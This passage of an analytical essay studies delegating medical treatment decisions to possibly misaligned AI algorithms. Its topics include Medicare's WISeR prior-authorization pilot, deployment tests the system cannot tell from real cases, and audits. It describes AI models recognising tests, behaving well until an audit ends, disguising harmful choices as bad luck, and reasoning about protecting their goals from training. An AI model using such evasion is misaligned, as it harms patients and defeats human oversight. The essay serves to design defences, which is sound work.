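*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) considers a principal that knows what the agent would most like to do but not what it would do if that were forbidden. Suppose a hospital permits doses of 0, 10 and 40 mg, and the algorithm's ideal dose for a patient is 20 mg. The algorithm might settle for 10 or 40, and the hospital can't tell which. If the hospital's payoff rises up to some best dose and falls after it, 20 mg is at least as good as the worse of 10 and 40 mg. The same is true of every dose between 10 and 40 mg, so permitting them all can't lower the payoff the hospital is guaranteed.

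This is why an unbroken range is always among the best rules under maximin when the decision is a single number. Unlike in Alonso and Matouschek's earlier result, the reason for using a range is the principal's uncertainty about the agent. Setting the ends of the range correctly still requires knowing the agent's ideal.

When a decision has several parts, such as a dose and a duration, a principal who doesn't know how the agent would respond to a limit can do best by either setting no limit or allowing no departure from the standard treatment. In an example in Alonso and colleagues' 2025 slides, the agent's ideal is equally likely to be any point in a disc of radius 1 around the standard treatment. The principal wants to depart from the standard in the same direction, but only a fraction λ as far. If λ is 0.6 and the principal knows that the agent will pick the permitted option nearest its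 ideal, it should allow departures of up to about 0.43. If it doesn't know how the agent would respond, it should set no limit when λ is 0.6 and allow no departure when λ is below one half.

Limits can backfire because an agent that can't have its first choice on one decision may change what it does on others. In a second example, the two sides disagree on some decisions and agree on others. If they agree on enough of them, the principal should leave the agent free on every decision, since restricting the disputed ones could distort the rest.

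These results support giving the agent discretion only when the agent's ideal choice is tolerable. They also don't directly apply to a yes-or-no treatment decision, which has no intermediate options.

### Using a misaligned system anyway

A hospital willing to use probabilities can accept some misalignment in exchange for skill. Herrmann and colleagues distinguish three properties of an agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it can access.

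Their strict result concerns an agent trusted with every possible decision. The agent must strictly prefer one act to another whenever the principal would do so after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. The insurer's algorithm fails this test even with a constant cost, because it would refuse some treatments that the hospital wants.

For a particular kind of decision, Herrmann and colleagues add up the errors of accepting gambles that lose and rejecting gambles that win, weighted by their size. If the principal and the agent face the same gambles, the principal does better by delegating when the agent's expected loss from errors is smaller than the principal's. In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box, but if he opens it, his own payoff is equally likely to be 4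 more than Alice's or 3 less.

Alice averages 2 by always opening the box. Letting Bob decide would give her an average of about 2.3 if he shared her aims, but it gives her only about 1.9 with the aims he has. The loss from his misalignment is slightly larger than the gain from his information, so she should decide for herself.

A partly misaligned algorithm can still be worth using if it has access to better options. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, worth 0.67 on average if she opens only those worth opening. Bob shares her beliefs and aims but also has access to two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.9. He could charge her a fee of up to about 1.2 per decision and still leave her better off. Similarly, with a constant cost and no limits, the insurer's algorithm scores 8 points against the hospital's 2, so the hospital gains by using it even if the hospital can't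 set the number of treatments.

To reduce the harm from misalignment, a hospital might try to train its own preferences into the algorithm. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Misaligned by Design* that this can make the algorithm learn less. Developers often train a diagnostic model to minimise a score, called a loss function, that penalises missed illness more heavily than false alarms. This gives the model the right incentive when it classifies patients but can weaken its incentive to learn who is ill.

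For example, suppose half of the patients are ill and each error carries a penalty of 1 point. A model that cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones loses 50 points per 100 patients, so it has 50 to gain by learning. If the penalty is instead 1.8 points for a missed illness and 0.2 for a false alarm, the model can flag everyone and lose only 10 points, which leaves only 10 to gain by learning. Autor and colleagues find that, in their applications, it is better to train with a loss that ignores these unequal penalties and adjust the predictions afterwards. A hospital could likewise obtain neutral estimates of benefit and set the treatment threshold itself.

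### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The United States is testing a payment scheme much like the insurer example. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required advance approval for more than a dozen procedures for Medicare patients in six states, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests and are encouraged to use AI, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

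The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays the companies a share of averted spending. It calculates their pay from requests that did not lead to a paid claim, according to its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for denying a request for advance approval starts from Medicare's average spending on that service in that region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If a doctor skips advance approval, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the payment for a denial starts from the actual amount of the claim.

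Several checks discourage needless refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician. The company pays to handle resubmissions but receives at most one payment per patient for each service, and it loses that payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can cut or withhold a company's pay or remove it from the pilot.

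### The first year's results

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Use of spinal steroid injections fell by 7 per cent in the pilot states and rose by 14 per cent elsewhere. Use of the other reviewed services fell by 22 per cent in the pilot states and 4 per cent elsewhere. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but never included did not change significantly, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop. The effect faded between the first and second quarters.

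The study cannot show whether patients needed the care they went without, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges. Use could fall by the same amount whether a company refused unnecessary care or care that patients needed.

Letters released in October show that CMS had doubts early in the year. According to Hanson, CMS told the New Jersey contractor in February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. The company said it had fixed most of the causes of the backlog. In March, CMS questioned the Washington contractor about its pattern of denials. The letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients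 used to have within about two weeks.

Accounts from outside the agency are harsher but less systematic. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous", while officials defend advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and costs. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the records, describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm.

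### Which results apply to WISeR

For requests made in advance, the company's incentives resemble those of the insurer with a constant cost. Refusing a steroid injection in Ohio earns the company the same basic amount whoever the patient is. It has a reason to refuse too many requests, but the formula gives it no reason to refuse the neediest patients first. When the company reviews claims after treatment, however, it earns more by refusing larger ones. If sicker patients have larger claims, its incentives could start to resemble those of the insurer with a steeply rising cost.

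The checks also give a company a reason to refuse requests that are unlikely to succeed on appeal, since it keeps its payment only if the refusal stands. These will often be the weakest cases medically, but they will also include requests from doctors who lack the staff to keep resubmitting. Those doctors' patients may need the treatment as much as anyone.

WISeR leaves out the safeguard in Frankel's theory, since CMS doesn't fix how many requests a company approves. Clinician review, audits and appeals have to limit refusals instead. CMS could set an approval rate, but it would need a separate one for each service, because under a single overall rate a company could approve cheap requests and refuse expensive ones. Skin substitutes for wounds account for the vast majority of spending on the services in the pilot, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR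 Model*.

An approval quota could also force a company to refuse a patient who qualifies under Medicare's coverage rules. Doctors may stop sending doubtful requests, which would raise the share that deserves approval. A company could meet its quota while leaving patients waiting for weeks, so any quota would need a deadline for decisions.

A simpler change would be to stop paying for refusals. WISeR's payments create a bias towards refusal that a fee for each review would not. Medicare pays its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. In both Frankel's model and that of Alonso and colleagues, bonuses can't improve the worst-case outcome the principal can guarantee, because the worst possible agent cares only about the money.

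Some patients could also get a minimum of care without approval. *Delegated Costly Screening* (Malladi, 2021) studies a policymaker who relies on a screener to decide how much evidence applicants must produce. Setting a minimum award serves the policymaker at least as well as leaving the screener free, even when the two disagree about what counts as an error. For a course of injections, CMS might cover the first automatically and require evidence only for later ones, but an implanted stimulator can't be divided in this way.

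Herrmann and colleagues' approach would compare WISeR with what it replaced, which for most of these procedures was paying without requiring prior approval. If an unnecessary procedure does as much harm as a necessary one does good, the pilot helps patients only when more than half of the procedures it prevents are unnecessary. Delays for patients who are eventually approved would raise that threshold. CMS chose services that it considers prone to waste, so the share may well be above half, but nobody has measured it.

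## Testing, comparing and auditing the algorithm

When a hospital fixes the number of treatments and the data are perfect, the algorithm is worth using only if it is more likely to be aligned than misaligned. The hospital could try to learn more about those odds by testing the algorithm before use, comparing it with rival products, or checking its results afterwards. An ordinary test reveals little about a capable misaligned system, because the system can choose the right patients during the test and the wrong ones later.

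### Tests the system cannot tell from real cases

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes hiding from the system which cases are tests. In the paper's model, the hospital runs N tests that imitate the real task and then decides whether to deploy the system. In each test and in the real task, the system takes either a good or a bad action. In the real task, the hospital gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one, while a misaligned system gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. If the hospital doesn't deploy the system, both get 0.

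A system that knows when it is in a test will pass every test and then misbehave, so the tests are worthless. Chen and colleagues therefore let the hospital impose *imperfect recall*. The hospital erases the system's memory between runs, or runs fresh copies, so that the system can't tell the first test from the last one or from the real task. It then has to take the good action with the same probability γ every time. If the hospital deploys it only after N good actions, a misaligned system expects

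γ^N × [R − (R + 1)γ].

If it always misbehaves, the hospital never deploys it. If it always behaves well, it reaches deployment but does what it least wants to do there. Its best choice lies in between:

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

This is always below R/(R + 1), so a misaligned system is almost certain to fail at least one test if there are enough of them. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. The table applies their formula to a system that gains as much from a bad action as it loses from a good one (R = 1), and to one that gains nine times as much (R = 9).

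| Number of tests | Chance of passing them all, R = 1 | Chance of passing them all, R = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 5% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 0.2% |

The second system has more to gain from deployment, so it behaves well more often in the tests. The hospital can use this to influence how the system behaves in the real task, which Chen and colleagues call the disciplining effect. With R = 9, the system is willing to behave well up to 90 per cent of the time if that gets it deployed. Suppose the hospital runs a very large number of tests and promises to deploy any system that behaves well in just under 90 per cent of them. A misaligned system then has to behave well in about 90 per cent of the tests to be deployed, and since it can't tell the real task from a test, it behaves well there with the same probability.

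If G is 1, the misaligned system is now worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the hospital. With a 20 per cent chance of misalignment, the hospital expects 0.6 if it deploys the system untested, 0.8 if it screens out every misaligned system, and 0.96 if it disciplines them instead. Chen and colleagues prove that disciplining is better than screening when R is greater than 1/G, and that with enough tests the hospital can get as close as it likes to the best payoff.

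### Keeping the promise

Disciplining works only if the hospital is bound by its deployment rule. If even a misaligned system were worth deploying, a hospital free to change its mind would deploy it whatever the test results, so the system would have no incentive to behave well. Screening works without a binding rule. In the example, a hospital that can't commit to a rule can get 0.8 but not 0.96.

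A hospital that can't erase the system's memory could vary the number of tests instead. Suppose it picks a number from 0 to 19 at random, runs that many tests, and deploys the system if it behaves well in all of them. A misaligned system does best by misbehaving at the first opportunity, since that may already be the real task, so the hospital catches it 19 times out of 20. But one time in 20, the hospital has to deploy the system without testing it, and a hospital that seriously suspected misalignment would be tempted to draw again.

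Chen and colleagues show that, because of this temptation, testing does no better than deciding on the hospital's initial suspicion alone if the system remembers its past and the hospital can go back on its plan. At the last point where deployment could happen, a system that has passed every test can identify the case as real and misbehaves. A suspicious hospital foresees this and refuses to deploy. A regulator or a contract could hold the hospital to its plan, but erasing the system's memory is safer if technically possible.

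The results also assume that the system sticks to the plan that looked best at the outset. But Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that an agent without memory may want to abandon its best plan partway through, depending on how it forms beliefs about where it is.

### Systems that recognise tests

Current models often recognise tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts, a judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice, up from 35 per cent for the previous version. cheema objects that the result is unclearly worded and that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

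Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A hospital has far less access to the model than its developer does, so it can hardly expect to be more certain that the model is aligned.

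Some models also consider how a test might change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard evaluations by the safety lab Apollo Research. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that its developers might train on its answers and that its actions could therefore shape later models. In these examples it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, and they recommend looking for such reasoning throughout training as well as in the finished model.

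The possibility of retraining or replacement after a failed test complicates the theory, because Chen and colleagues assume that a misaligned system's only reason to pass a test is to be deployed. If a system expects a failed test to lead to training that changes its goals, it has another reason to behave well in tests, which makes it harder to catch. If it expects the vendor to replace it with a successor that shares its goals, it loses less by failing, so the prospect of failure is a weaker deterrent. Chen and colleagues leave retraining to later work.

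### How realistic the tests must be

Chen and colleagues prove that screening with enough tests still catches a misaligned system that recognises some of them, provided that every clue the system might see in the real task also appears in some of the tests. To gain anything from deployment, the system must be fairly likely to misbehave after at least one of these clues. That clue will eventually appear in a test where the system misbehaves, and the hospital will catch it.

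"Eventually" may be a long time. Suppose that every real case looks real but only some of the tests do, and that a misaligned system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. For a system with R = 1, the same model gives these chances of passing every test:

| Share of tests that look real | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
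| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a hospital starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of misalignment, passing ten convincing tests, which the system can't distinguish from real work, can lower it to 0.004 per cent. If only one test in 100 is convincing, ten passes lower it to about 9 per cent. A few convincing tests are therefore more useful than a long series that the system can recognise as tests.

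Hospitals can test the algorithm on real patients without acting on its choices. The algorithm could choose from the current waiting list while doctors continue to make the decisions. Nothing in the inputs would then mark the case as a test, as long as later records didn't show the algorithm whether the hospital had followed its choices.

Scoring the algorithm's answers is harder. Chen and colleagues assume that the hospital can see whether each action in a test was good, but it can't see this for a single ablation. It can instead use a completed randomised trial, by having the algorithm choose which of the trial's patients it would treat and comparing the outcomes of those who were randomly assigned the treatment with those who weren't. The difference estimates the average benefit for the kind of patient the algorithm selects. But the algorithm may select few of the trial's patients, which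 would make the estimate rough, and a model trained on the published trial data might recognise the test.

### Setting misaligned systems against each other

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can manage without an aligned system by drawing on several systems that are misaligned in different ways. A doctor has to choose an action a without knowing the true state y, such as the patient's diagnosis. The doctor's payoff is u(a, y), and the payoff of system i is Uᵢ(a, y). The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state

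|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

This means that some weighted average of the systems' aims is within ε of the doctor's. No single system's aims have to be that close, and nobody has to know the weights.

Each vendor first commits to a way of answering questions, and the doctor then makes the best use of the answers. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, where no vendor could do better by changing its own system alone, the doctor gets at least what one perfectly aligned system would provide, minus 2ε. This version of the result requires that an aligned system could tell the doctor which action is best.

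To see why, suppose the doctor were getting less than that. Any vendor could switch to the answers an aligned system would give, and the doctor would act on them in the same way whichever vendor switched. The switch would raise the doctor's payoff by more than 2ε. The weighted average of the vendors' payoffs follows the doctor's to within ε, so it would rise too. At least one vendor would then gain by switching, so this could not be an equilibrium.

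Their medical example involves systems sponsored by competing drug companies. Suppose there are three, and each system's utility is the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If the doctor must choose one of the three drugs, the equally weighted average of the utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Adding a constant doesn't affect the choice, so ε is 0 and the doctor does as well as with an aligned system.

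If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average leans towards prescribing by 0.1. With equal weights, ε is then 0.05, and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.1 per patient. More sponsors would reduce the allowed loss, to 0.03 with ten of them.

Competition can't remove a flaw that all the systems share. If every vendor earned 0.3 from any prescription, every weighted average would favour prescribing by 0.3, however many vendors there were. Risk scores that all predicted cost instead of illness would have the same problem. If every system were hostile to the patient, the guarantee would offer no protection, because any average of their reversed aims would also be reversed.

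### Evidence for the condition

Collina and colleagues tested how closely a mix of systems can match a user's aims. In one experiment, a language model with a fixed prompt stood in for the human and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The imperfect systems were the same model given 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single system. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 71 per cent. On the film ratings, an unweighted average did worse than the best single system, so the weights matter. On opinion-poll questions, mixtures of nine language models also came closer to individual people's answers than any one model did.

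These experiments measured average error, but the theorem uses the largest error over all actions and states. A mixture could match a doctor's aims in nearly every case and still be far off in the few that matter most. Rewording one prompt may also produce less variety, and fewer shared faults, than a real market would.

Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets of up to six systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second system usually brought a significant improvement.

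In one version of the theorem, as in hospital purchasing, the buyer evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one. The guarantee holds even if an aligned system couldn't convey everything the buyer needs to know, but the buyer has to judge correctly how well each system will perform. A system that behaves better during the evaluation than afterwards violates this assumption, so hospitals still need convincing tests even when vendors compete. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that the model is demanding, since the vendors must reach the equilibrium of a very complicated game and the user must draw the right conclusions from their answers.

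### How many patients an audit needs

Once the algorithm is in use, the hospital can check how the treated patients do. If the condition rarely clears up untreated, a recovery shows that the treatment worked. In the earlier design that treats 30 of 180 patients, 80 of whom would benefit, the success rate among the treated is 100 per cent at best, 44 per cent if the algorithm selects patients at random and 33 per cent at worst.

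Good performance can be detected quickly, since random selection would produce four successes in a row only 4 per cent of the time. Distinguishing a hostile algorithm from one that selects at random takes much longer. A test with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a random selector and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the worst algorithm needs about 120 treated patients. With 30 treatment places for every 180 patients, this requires a group of 720. By then a hostile algorithm would have given 80 people a needless treatment and helped 40.

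However, the hospital can stop before settling that question, because both success rates are below 50 per cent, the rate at which treatment breaks even. Distinguishing 33 per cent from 50 per cent requires only about 55 treated patients.

Restricting the inputs makes a hostile algorithm less harmful but also harder to detect. With unrestricted data, the algorithm could choose only patients who can't benefit, but six failures in a row would expose it, since random selection produces such a run only 3 per cent of the time. A more careful hostile algorithm would include enough successes to make its failures look like bad luck. If it picked the worst candidates half the time and chose at random otherwise, its success rate in the restricted design would be 39 per cent, and distinguishing that from the 44 per cent expected under random selection would take about 490 treated patients.

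These figures assume that the hospital knows the base rate. If it doesn't, a success rate of 33 per cent might only mean that fewer patients can benefit than the hospital thought. The hospital could fill some of the places by lottery and compare those patients with the ones the algorithm chose. Telling 33 from 44 per cent with the same reliability takes about 240 patients in each group.

### The patients nobody treats

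A hospital can't tell which untreated patients would have benefited, but if it knows the base rate, it can work out how many it missed. When 80 of 180 patients would benefit from treatment, and only 10 of the 30 treated do, the other 70 must be among the 150 untreated. If the hospital treats only the patients the algorithm picks, it stops learning about the rest, so a change in the base rate could go unnoticed. Lottery places also help the hospital detect such a change.

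The problem is worse where treatment usually works, because the algorithm is then choosing which patients to leave out. Suppose 100 of 180 patients would benefit and the algorithm excludes 30, using the restricted inputs described earlier for this kind of group. The success rate among the 150 treated patients is 67 per cent at best, 56 per cent if the exclusions are random and 53 per cent at worst. Distinguishing the worst case from random exclusion takes about 3,100 treated patients.

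The hospital would learn much faster by overriding the algorithm and treating a random sample of the patients it excluded. Two thirds of these patients would benefit if the algorithm were as harmful as possible, compared with 56 per cent if it excluded patients at random. About 120 overrides would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

### A system that waits

A hostile algorithm that can detect when the audit ends can behave well until then. Suppose it chooses perfectly during an audit of the first 120 treated patients in the group of 180, which gains the hospital 120 points. If it then switches to choosing the worst candidates, the hospital loses a third of a point per treated patient. The hospital's overall record will show a net benefit until another 360 patients have been treated, even though the algorithm has been doing harm since the audit ended.

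A running audit limited to recent patients would reveal the change sooner, but it would still require data from dozens of patients treated after the change. To catch a change faster, the hospital needs a way to judge individual choices, such as an expert panel that reviews the full record, including data the algorithm did not receive.

Economists have studied when to check an agent's report since Robert Townsend's 1979 model, in which a principal can pay to verify it. Bayrak and Bichler (2025) trace the later work in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider a principal who gives a good to one of several agents and can't pay or charge them, but can pay to check their claims. The best rule sets a threshold, so that the principal pays for a check only if a claim is strong enough to change the default choice. A hospital could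 likewise concentrate its reviews on cases where the algorithm's decision differs from what doctors would have done.

Random reviews limit the harm from an algorithm that behaves well at first and misbehaves later. If the hospital reviews 5 per cent of treated patients at random, and a review always exposes a deliberately bad choice, a hostile algorithm will have made 20 bad choices on average by the time the hospital catches it, no matter when it starts. If a review exposes only half of the bad choices, the average is 40. The hospital has to pick which patients to review after the algorithm has made its choices, and in a way the algorithm can't predict. If the hospital reviewed only patients who died or complained, for example, the algorithm could avoid detection by choosing people whom treatment would neither help nor harm.

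### What inspection can guarantee

Inspection deters an agent only if the agent has something to lose. In Bayrak and Bichler's auction, the seller keeps the buyer's bid as a deposit, later finds out what the object was worth to the buyer, and pays a reward if the bid was truthful. When that value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller earns about 0.38 on average, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price.

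The advantage of inspection disappears for a cautious seller who knows only the range of possible values. Under maximin, the worst case is a buyer who certainly has the lowest value, and inspection can't improve on charging that amount. Inspection does raise the guarantee if the seller also knows limits on the average value. It also helps a seller who minimises the largest regret, even one who knows only the range.

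A hospital could ask a vendor for a deposit and return it according to the success rate among treated patients. The deposit would give the vendor a reason to look for faults and to refuse sponsorship of the kind Practice Fusion accepted. It wouldn't change the aims of an algorithm that became misaligned without the vendor's knowledge. A fully hostile algorithm can't achieve its aims by behaving well indefinitely, so inspection can limit how long it does harm but can't give it a reason to stop.

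### What current rules monitor

Medical-device rules focus on visible harm. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it recurred. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These duties don't cover all medical software, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support tools if clinicians can review the basis of the advice themselves.

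The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to collect data on how a device performs throughout its life, and to report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents. An algorithm that chose badly from the first day would produce no such increase. A needless ablation that went smoothly would probably not count as an incident under either system, and a patient who never received a useful treatment would be even less likely to appear in the reports. To detect these failures, a hospital would itself have to track success rates by patient group and allocate some places by lottery.

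Early review, as in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, which are usually present from the start. Spreading the pilot's 250 reviews at random over the first 5,000 patients would better guard against a system that starts making harmful decisions only after early review ends.
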